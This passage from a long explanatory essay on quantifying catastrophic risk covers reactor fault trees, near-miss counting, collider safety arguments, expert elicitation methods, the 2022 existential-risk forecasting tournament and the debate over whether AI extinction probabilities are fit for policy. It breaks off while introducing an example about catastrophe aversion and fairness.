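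Two months after the commission's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident revived the method, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks of cooling water and operator mistakes as major contributors to the risk, and both played a part in the accident. By 1982 the commission was using such models to review licences and decide what to inspect.

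Fault trees are better suited to comparing risks within a reactor than to estimating its total risk. They can show that one valve causes more danger than another even if both probabilities are too low by the same factor. Lewis and colleagues note that the study had traced much of the risk at one type of reactor to a valve problem, which the industry then dealt with. But comparing reactors with cars or meteorites requires the total risk, which was the least reliable part of the study.

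### Predicted and observed accidents

By the mid-2010s, American reactors had run for about 3,800 reactor-years and all reactors worldwide for about 15,000. The 1975 estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years implied about 0.2 meltdowns in the United States and 0.75 worldwide over that time. How badly the estimate failed depends on what counts as an accident.

| What is counted | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
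|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, United States only | 1 | 1 in 3,800 | 17% |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 4% |
| The same, counting each of Fukushima's three melted reactors | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.1% |
| A wider list of accidents that damaged a reactor core | 8 | 1 in 1,900 | About 1 in 800,000 |

The American record is compatible with the estimate, since one accident is weak evidence about a rate. The worldwide record is harder to reconcile with it, though the last two rows overstate the conflict. Their probabilities assume independent accidents, but one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Rasmussen's team studied only American water-cooled reactors, but Chernobyl had a very different design.

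After Fukushima, critics complained that the models gave far lower accident rates than history did, and that they had not predicted what happened there. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a set of questions and answers by the regulator's staff, suggests that the first complaint relies on an oversimplified analysis. One reason to agree is that operators and regulators changed reactors after each accident, so the average over all past years may overstate the present risk. In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, Rose and Sweeting look for signs of such learning in the accident record.

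Learning can explain why today's estimates are lower than the historical rate, but it cannot account for a 1975 estimate that was too low for the reactors of its own time. It also doesn't correct for causes that the analysts left out. According to the National Academies' *Appendix I*, Japanese risk assessments before Fukushima covered only events that began inside the plant. They left out earthquakes and tsunamis, so even perfect data on pumps and valves would not have revealed the danger from either.

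### Counting near misses

Analysts can use near misses to check a model before the disaster happens. Lewis and colleagues describe an accident that requires three independent failures, each with a probability of 1 in 100. The accident has a probability of one in a million, but the first two failures would occur together about 100 times for every accident. Engineers could learn a lot from these near misses.

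They can also treat each one as a fraction of an accident. Suppose ten incidents in 1,000 reactor-years each had a 1 in 50 chance of ending in a meltdown. Together they count as a fifth of a meltdown, which gives a rate of one per 5,000 reactor-years even though no reactor melted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes a 1982 study for the American regulator that took a similar approach. Its analysts screened 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 events that could have led to severe damage. Three Mile Island ranked first, and the 1975 fire at Alabama's Browns Ferry plant ranked second.

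Martin Hellman's model of nuclear war works in a similar way. He counted three events in 50 years that might have started a crisis like the one over Cuban missiles, and one of the three did. He then judged that such a crisis had a 10 to 50 percent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that such use had a 10 to 50 percent chance of leading to full-scale war. The lowest and highest results are:

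3/50 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002 a year

3/50 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005 a year

At 100 million deaths per war, that is between 20,000 and 500,000 expected deaths a year. The whole 25-fold range comes from the last two steps, for which Hellman had no frequencies.

In 2013, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler modelled a different route to nuclear war, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack. They used a fault tree to combine the rate of false alarms, the chance that an alarm would come during a crisis, and the chance that leaders would respond by launching missiles. Their results spanned more than a factor of a hundred. Baum and colleagues later described 14 ways a nuclear war could begin and listed 60 historical incidents that might have led to one, but they did not calculate a total probability.

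### Fragility or working safeguards?

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm. One could conclude that peace had depended on one man's judgment, or that a safeguard had worked, since the Soviet Union had put a person there to catch such errors. The same disagreement arises over every near miss, so counting more of them cannot settle it.

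Suppose there have been n near misses in 81 years and none led to war. The rate of near misses is n/81 a year. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next one leads to war is 1/(n + 2). Multiplying the two gives 0.6 percent a year for two near misses, 1.1 percent for 20 and 1.2 percent for 60. Applying Laplace's rule to the 81 years and ignoring near misses also gives 1.2 percent. A longer list of near misses makes them look more common but each one less dangerous, and the two effects nearly cancel.

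Near misses therefore add information only if analysts can find out how close each one came to disaster. Lewis and colleagues explain why this is difficult. A meteorite that lands within a hundred yards of someone is a near miss because it could just as easily have landed on them. Hundreds of cars pass within five feet of a driver on a two-way street every day, but those are not near misses because the other drivers are steering.

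The fire at Browns Ferry had elements of both. It disabled safety systems that were supposed to be independent, partly because the builders had broken the rules for separating those systems' cables. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven valves that relieved pressure in the reactor, and the only pump still supplying water was too small to cope for long. They repaired the valves in time. Lewis and colleagues give the staff much of the credit for saving the reactor, though a mistake by workers had started the fire.

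Rasmussen's team had estimated a 1 in 300 chance that this fire would melt the core. The last four valves failed when the tank of compressed air they shared ran out after heavy use, but the team's calculation treated the timing as random and gave a 63 percent chance that they would have failed sooner. By the same logic, a car that used up a full tank in 250 miles would have about a one in seven chance of going 500 miles on the next. Lewis and colleagues declined to say whether 1 in 300 was too high or too low, and thought investigators should concentrate on what had failed and why.

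For Petrov's alarm, the equivalent questions are whether another officer would also have judged it false, and whether his superiors would have caught the mistake if he had not. Good answers could greatly raise or lower the estimate.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a model with every known cause in it may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the chance of a catastrophe if the argument behind the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall risk is:

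P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Then:

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the expected death toll rises from 8 to about 8,000. Nearly all of this risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, so improving the original calculation would hardly change the answer.

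The correction matters much less for larger probabilities. With the same assumptions about flaws, the 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000 would rise by about 2 percent. But even a tiny doubt greatly changes General Electric's estimate of 1 in 400 trillion. If there was a one in a million chance that the company was wrong and the commission's staff were right, the risk was at least one in a billion, about 400,000 times the company's figure.

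Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Experts can also make serious mistakes in high-stakes work. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield the equivalent of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It yielded 15 megatons because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

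A flawed argument can overstate a risk as well as understate it, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion and could rise by far more. Ord and colleagues also allow for errors in their own reasoning. If there were only a 10 percent chance that they were right to raise the estimate to one in a million, the result would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the original figure.

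### Particle colliders

Physicists faced this problem around 2000, before starting a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people feared that the collider might create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

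One group concluded that the chance of disaster over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, which both groups treated as ample reassurance. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied that limit by the six billion people then alive and got up to 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, gave up to 60,000. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd".

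Kent said that these were upper bounds and not estimates. According to accepted physics, the true risk was zero, and so were the expected deaths. The figure of 120 is therefore not comparable to a count of road deaths, but it shows that the bound alone could not prove the experiment safe. The second group first described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they withdrew the remark and relied more on their theoretical arguments.

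The bounds were also weaker than they looked. The second group set theirs at the level where cosmic rays would be expected to produce one dangerous strangelet on the Moon in its lifetime. The Moon would still have had a 37 percent chance of surviving at that level, so its survival is poor evidence that the risk is lower. The usual 95 percent confidence would require three expected strangelets instead of one, which raises the most cautious limit to about 3 in 100,000. Kent added this point in 2015 while correcting his own paper, which for twelve years had given that limit as twice its true value.

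For comparison, Kent took a British rule for nuclear waste, which allowed at most a one in a million chance per year of an event that might kill about five people. Scaling that limit to an event that would kill everyone gives about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Some people involved in collider policy preferred to compare the risk with that of human extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable natural danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. Good scientists make mistakes too often for any single argument about colliders to plausibly establish a risk as low as 10⁻¹⁵.

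Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the first group's argument. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the yearly risk the group was trying to rule out. They also say that Tegmark and Bostrom later found a real flaw in the safety case, which didn't account for the fact that only survivors could check the record. But if Thomas is right that survival counts as ordinary evidence, there was no such flaw, so it can be hard even to tell which arguments have failed.

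A safety case is stronger if it rests on several arguments. For CERN's Large Hadron Collider, the physicists Giddings and Mangano argued that any microscopic black holes it made would evaporate. If they didn't evaporate, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and the Earth would long ago have stopped similar ones made by cosmic rays and survived. If that was wrong too, any black hole that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail before the collider could be dangerous. But their chances of failure cannot simply be multiplied, because one mistake about basic physics could undermine more than one of them.

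### What to assume if the argument fails

The least certain number in the formula is the risk if the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that for the collider "we really have very little idea" what it is. In the table, only this number changes, while the calculated risk stays at 1 in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk | Expected deaths among eight billion people |
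|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | 16 |

The formula gives a good reason to distrust a calculated risk of one in a billion, but it does not provide a better figure. Quoting one in a million as the corrected risk replaces a calculation with a guess. Ord and colleagues use their numbers only as an illustration. For the Large Hadron Collider, they work backwards from what society might accept. If the limit were 1,000 expected deaths and the chance of a flaw were 1 in 10,000, the risk if there were a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They think nobody should assume a figure that low without an argument for it.

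That demand may be too strict. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and a bridge usually stands even if the proof that it will contains a mistake. If the safety argument fails, the estimated risk should return to roughly what a well-informed person would have thought without it. For strangelets that estimate would be small, because Kent lists five conditions that must all hold before one could destroy the Earth, including that stable strange matter exists and that the collider can make it in a dangerous form. Multiplying the probabilities of the five conditions would risk the same mistake as with the mains supply and the generator, because if current theory is wrong about the first condition, it may well be wrong about the others.

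## Asking experts for probabilities

Analysts cannot measure the risk that remains if a safety argument fails, or the chance that someone will release an engineered virus, so they rely on the judgment of specialists. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists and combining them. It has a reasonable record on quantities that can be checked later. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction, and respected forecasters disagree about its probability by a factor of six or more. In one case, changing how the question was asked lowered the public's estimates by a factor of more than 500,000.

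### From a question to a number

Experts who are asked for a probability need a precise definition of the event. "A severe engineered pandemic" could mean a thousand deaths or a billion, and two experts who picture different events may give different probabilities even if they agree on how likely each event is. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 exercise that produced the nuclear forecasts mentioned earlier, participants estimated the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. The organisers spent about six months on such definitions, according to an 80,000 Hours interview with one of them, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The definition of an AI catastrophe took three pages because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for everything from annoyance to extinction.

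The analyst then chooses the experts. People often study a danger because it worries them, so a panel from one field may begin with high estimates. Adding outsiders shows how much the estimates depend on who is asked, though it doesn't remove that bias.

Few people know enough to estimate the probability of every step in a catastrophe, so a risk analyst splits the question up, much as an engineer does with a fault tree, and asks a different expert about each step. An intelligence analyst might put the chance that a capable group tries to make a pandemic virus at 2 percent a year. A virologist might give such a group a 10 percent chance of success, and an epidemiologist might give the virus a 5 percent chance of killing 80 million people once released. Multiplying the three gives 1 in 10,000 a year. The virologist must estimate the chance of success for the kind of group that would try, or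 the multiplication will combine estimates about different kinds of group.

Experts give their first estimates in private, so that the most senior person can't set everyone's estimate. Then they compare reasons, which may reveal that someone has missed a fact or misread the definition, and revise their estimates in private.

Finally, the analyst combines the experts' answers, and the choice of formula can affect the result more than the discussion did. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

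| Way of combining | Result |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.2% |
| Median | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean (the fifth root of the five figures multiplied together) | 0.06% |

If all five experts are equally believable, expected deaths should be calculated from the arithmetic mean of their probabilities. But one expert's estimate accounts for 90 percent of that mean, so replacing the other four would hardly change it. A single extreme answer has little effect on the median, but the median also ignores how extreme that answer is. The tournament's headline figures are medians.

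### Testing the experts first

All three formulas treat every expert as equally reliable. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which tests the experts first. Each expert answers perhaps ten or twenty "seed" questions to which the analyst knows the answers and the expert does not. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, chosen so that the truth should have a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance, respectively, of lying below them.

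If an expert judges their own uncertainty well, about 5 percent of the true answers will fall in the lowest band, 45 percent in each of the two middle bands and 5 percent in the highest. With N questions, Cooke compares the observed share s in each band with the expected share p:

2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

A larger result means a worse fit. Cooke converts it into a calibration score, which is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by bad luck. (The conversion uses the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.) He multiplies that score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, because anyone can be well calibrated by giving very wide ones. The product sets the expert's weight. Here are three imaginary volcanologists who each answer 20 questions.

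| Expert | True answers in each band, lowest to highest | Calibration score | Information (narrowness) | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 | 1 | 45% |
| Ben | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 2 | 55% |
| Carl | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 3 | 0.02% |

Carl gave the narrowest ranges, but half of the true answers fell outside them when only a tenth should have, so the method gives his estimates almost no weight.

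In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, a coordinator sends them a summary of the figures and reasons, and they revise their answers over two or more rounds. The analyst usually takes the median of the final answers. Related methods add open discussion between two private rounds. Delphi relies on the exchange of reasons to correct mistakes and lacks the test that Cooke's method uses to discount overconfident experts.

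Researchers have disputed whether Cooke's weights beat a simple average. The decision analyst Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that early comparisons had tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them, which favours weighting. Colson and Cooke (2017) responded with data from 33 studies, setting the weights with 80 percent of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. The weights outscored the simple average in 26 of the studies, as measured by calibration multiplied by information.

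The weighted combinations did better than the simple averages because their ranges were narrower. They were about twice as informative, but their calibration was only about three-quarters as good. That trade-off works well for an engineer who needs a usable estimate of how fast a pipe corrodes, but it is less attractive for a catastrophe, where the main worry is leaving out the high end.

The seed questions used to test experts must also resemble the real question. Researchers can test a volcanologist on past eruptions, but they have no past human extinctions on which to test an AI specialist.

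### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Some participants were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate. The others were superforecasters, whose good records came from predicting political and economic events a year or two ahead. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts within their own group, then discussed them in mixed teams, and finally looked at other teams' work. They could revise their forecasts at each stage.

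The organisers paid for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, under which people expect their best score if they report what they believe. Questions about 2100 will resolve too late for such payments, so for the longest-range questions the organisers also asked people to predict what superforecasters and experts would say, and paid them for getting close. They had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions. People paid to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. That result supports the method for short-run questions, but for 2100 it works only if the group whose answers people are predicting knows something about the risks. The published medians mostly come from forecasts made without the incentive to predict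 others' answers.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall medians, and Karger gave those for individual causes in the interview.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | About the same |
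| More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| The same, caused by AI | 12% | 2% |

In the rows for AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that row's field. The two groups agreed about natural causes, for which asteroid counts and the age of our species provide something like a base rate, so the experts were not simply more pessimistic about everything. The groups' estimates differed most, in proportion, for risks without such data.

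Months of argument did little to narrow the disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters. The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI fell from 6 to 3 percent, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent, so the gap shrank from a factor of 12 to a factor of 8. Karger warned against reading much into even that change, since news about AI safety during the tournament might have influenced the experts. Some exchanges made no progress. In one, an expert relied on the figures in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence.

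In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for support for what they already believed, especially when the outcome was too far off for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. The researchers point out that the people most worried about AI gave extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and overestimated how worried others were. A more mundane explanation is that comment threads are a poor way to change minds. Participants complained of slow replies and hasty notes, and about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

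The estimates also depend on who takes part. The experts were volunteers, and 42 percent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks very seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong. Karger doesn't assume the truth lies between the two medians.

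For pandemics, we can compare the forecasts with the models described earlier. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) reproduces the tournament's forecasts of the chance that a non-engineered pathogen will kill more than 1 percent of humanity by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 3.6 percent and the experts' was 8.1 percent. The corrected curve from Marani and colleagues implies roughly 6 to 13 percent, depending on whether the deaths fall in one year or three. Madhav and colleagues' simulations, which put the chance of 80 million deaths at about 0.8 percent a year, imply about 46 percent. The superforecasters' median was below both models' estimates, although critics often suspect forecasters of inflating catastrophic risks.

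### What the first results showed

The organisers have since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The most striking errors reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* were underestimates of AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. They expected machines to be removing 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

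Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat the educated public. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. But individuals did not beat a rule that always predicted no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not occur.

The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but the correlation between accuracy and beliefs about extinction was close to zero for every risk. Weighting forecasters by their accuracy scores, similar to Cooke's method, would therefore probably have changed the tournament's estimates very little.

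A follow-up study brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger of AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. They searched for questions, answerable by 2030, that would change their minds. The best one they found would have closed the gap by only about one percentage point on average. Yet when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of very bad outcomes, the worried group said 40 percent and the sceptics 30 percent. Much of the disagreement was about timing, which strongly affects any annual figure calculated by dividing a risk by a number of years.

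### One in fifteen million

A survey of 912 college graduates accompanied the tournament. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave answers between those of the superforecasters and the experts. In a second survey, the researchers asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X" and gave them ten familiar probabilities for comparison. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

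| Median estimate for 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", beside familiar examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

People usually compare a feared catastrophe with lightning to put an existing probability estimate in context. In this survey, respondents saw the lightning comparison before they estimated the probability of extinction, and it influenced their estimates. Reporting that the public considers extinction less likely than death by lightning would therefore present an effect of the comparison as a finding about public opinion.

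The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the design cannot show which change mattered. Being asked again may also have suggested to people that their first answer was too high. In a later version, the researchers removed the lowest example, and several respondents picked the lowest remaining number. Those respondents may have meant only "as unlikely as possible", in which case their answers were not probability estimates.

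The lower figures are not necessarily more trustworthy. The asteroid comparison used in the debate over particle colliders put the risk of human extinction from an impact at roughly one in a billion a year, or about 1 in 13 million by 2100. The public's second answer for extinction from all causes was lower than this estimate for asteroids alone, so it left no room for war, disease or AI.

Comparisons can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that deadly allergies were probably more common than deadly lightning and changed her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The actual figure is about 1 in 50,000. The comparison helped because she knew something about both causes of death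 and could tell which was more likely. But few people can tell whether extinction is more likely than a given baby becoming president.

The Forecasting Research Institute says that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but when a researcher asks about an unlikely event, they start to imagine it and overestimate its probability. It also says that many people have little sense of how small these probabilities are. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, once gave 15 percent as an optimistic estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity.

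As of the interview, nobody had repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts. One of the institute's employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect among people who work with probabilities or already hold firm views. That seems likely, but as another commenter replied, an effect far weaker than 600,000-fold could still be a thousandfold. The experts' 3 percent estimate may therefore be partly a result of asking them for a percentage.

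### Are the numbers fit for policy?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on such figures at all. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

One way to justify a probability is to point to similar past cases, as a car insurer does. For AI, the candidates include the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor find that none of them bears on whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A count of deaths caused by AI so far wouldn't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that extrapolating from those deaths would probably give a tiny risk, but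 that this estimate would apply to today's systems, not the future ones people fear.

A forecaster can also work from a theory, as astronomers do when they combine the number of asteroids with the physics of dust. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and politics, so forecasters must rely on personal judgment, which varied widely in the tournament. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too close to zero to see on a graph.

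We normally trust people's judgment because of their record. Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument is that a good record on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of skill with tiny probabilities. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1 percent chance, another gives it one in a million, and it doesn't happen. The first scores 0.0001 and the second practically zero. On an ordinary question about something that does happen, a forecast of 70 percent scores 0.05 worse than a forecast of 80 percent, a difference 500 times as large. The first forecaster could therefore overstate every tiny risk 10,000-fold and still get the better overall score by being slightly more accurate on ordinary questions such as elections.

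They support this with a thought experiment in which two forecasters know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. They calculate that reliably identifying the better forecaster would take about a trillion questions with the Brier score, and about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. They conclude that a habit of exaggerating such risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

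That goes too far, because their calculation gives the two forecasters different questions, with probabilities spread evenly over the whole range. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic score, and if every question concerned an event with a chance below 1 percent, about 1,000 would be enough. The rule of three shows why such a test is practical. Someone who gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1 percent chance, and sees none of them happen, is probably exaggerating the risks. Karger's colleagues have begun experiments on rare events with known frequencies, and early results suggest that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others.

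Such tests can show that a person is saying 1 percent when they should say one in a million, but confirming that one in a million is right would take about three million questions. A person who learns to estimate deaths from bee stings also learns to use base rates, which don't exist for extinction caused by AI. So the experiments may help forecasters express a belief about extinction better without making the belief better informed.

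Narayanan and Kapoor add reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Scoring rules also lead an uncertain forecaster to report the average of the probabilities they consider plausible, which can be well above the median. Someone who finds 1 percent and one in a million equally plausible should report about 0.5 percent. This averaging isn't a bias when estimating expected deaths, because they depend on the average probability.

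Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that everyone who discusses policy makes forecasts, and that words such as "negligible" are forecasts too vague to check. Numbers also make it possible to follow changes. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34 percent in mid-December 2021, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. Two days before that last jump, Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. The example shows the value of forecasting a fairly likely event with troops already at the border, but it doesn't answer the argument about tiny probabilities.

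Narayanan and Kapoor recommend against restricting AI development, partly because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. One of their readers identified this as a weaker point, asking how they can know what would increase that risk if nobody can estimate it. They argue separately that whoever wants to limit people's freedom must justify the figures used to support the limits. But this is a view about who carries the burden of proof, and someone who thinks a government's first duty is to prevent disasters could place the burden on those who oppose restrictions.

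Karger suggests using the disputed figures to test whether a decision changes when one group's estimate replaces the other's. Clancy's report does this for the question of whether faster scientific progress is worth the added danger of engineered pandemics. If the pandemics stop short of ending civilisation, the benefits outweigh the danger on either group's forecasts. If extinction is included, the experts' implied yearly risk is about 140 times the superforecasters', and the answer can depend on which group one believes. A government could act with some confidence on the first result, but would have to admit that the second depends on that choice.

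The superforecasters were less worried about AI partly because they expected regulation and collective caution to keep dangerous systems out of use. Their 0.38 percent forecast therefore already includes the effect of precautions, which makes it a bad reason to do without them.

### Asking about smaller steps

In newer studies, researchers ask experts about parts of the problem that are closer to their experience. For a 2025 study of AI-assisted pandemics, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The median estimate rose to 1.5 percent for a scenario in which AI models matched a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. With safeguards on those models and compulsory screening of synthetic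 DNA orders, it fell to about 0.4 percent.

Most of the specialists did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but tests in the spring of 2025 indicated that one model already had. One advantage of a conditional question is that people can check the condition even if the catastrophe has not happened. The specialists' answers now imply a risk of 1.5 percent without the safeguards. Some might lower that estimate after learning of the test results, though, reasoning that a test AI passed so early must leave out much of what makes a virus hard to produce.

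Other researchers have applied the same approach to computer crime. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which experts looked at the hacking tasks an AI model could complete and estimated how much that ability would help a real attacker. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to nine kinds of attack. The researchers split each attack into steps and used a Delphi study to estimate how AI would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. They also had language models act as experts, then combined the estimates by simulation.

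Cyberattacks happen every day, so within a few years investigators can compare many of these estimates with what attackers did. Estimates from experts who turn out to be overconfident can then count for less, as Carl's did. These checks would not test estimates of how likely a damaging attack is to end civilisation, and the experts would still have no cases of that to learn from.

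## Whether equal expected deaths deserve equal priority

Suppose all the estimates were exact. One hazard kills 1,000 people every year, and another kills a billion people once in a million years on average. Both have an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year, so a government that cared only about expected deaths would treat them as equally serious. Many people feel the second is worse, and some regulators have adopted rules that reflect this view.

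Risk analysts use the term "catastrophe aversion" for a preference for many small accidents over one large accident with the same expected deaths. There are good reasons to worry more about a billion-death event, but most of them concern harms other than the deaths, and a penalty on large death tolls is a poor way to account for those harms.

### The case for equal weight

A person who dies in a pandemic loses as much as a person who dies alone on a road. If each death matters equally, 1,000 deaths in one disaster are as bad as 1,000 separate ones, and a policy that treats them differently can lead to more deaths.

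The usual way to give large accidents extra weight is to set the social cost of an accident with N deaths at N^b, with b greater than 1. Suppose a ministry can afford only one of two programmes. Road barriers would prevent 100 separate deaths a year. Stronger tanks at a chemical plant would remove a 1 percent yearly chance of an explosion that kills 5,000 people, or 50 expected deaths a year. With b at 1.2, the explosion has a social cost of 5,000^1.2, or about 27,500, and 1 percent of that is 275, compared with 100 for the road deaths. The ministry would choose the tanks, and on average 50 more people would die each year than if it had chosen the barriers.

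Nobody knows what b should be. If b is 1.1, the billion-death hazard is about 8 times as serious as 1,000 separate deaths a year. The ratio rises to 63 if b is 1.2 and to a billion if b is 2.

In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) reviewed the evidence and rejected every formula based only on the death toll, including a simple count of deaths. An accident's effect on society depends partly on what people think it reveals about future accidents. The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody outright, yet it damaged the nuclear industry more than many crashes that killed hundreds damaged the airlines. Slovic and his colleagues recommended that analysts work out an accident's likely consequences instead of raising its death toll to a power.

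### Avoiding catastrophe and sharing risk fairly

*Equity and Public Risk* (Keeney, 1980) showed that catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness. Suppose there are two people, Ann and Bob, and four arrangements that each cause one death on average.

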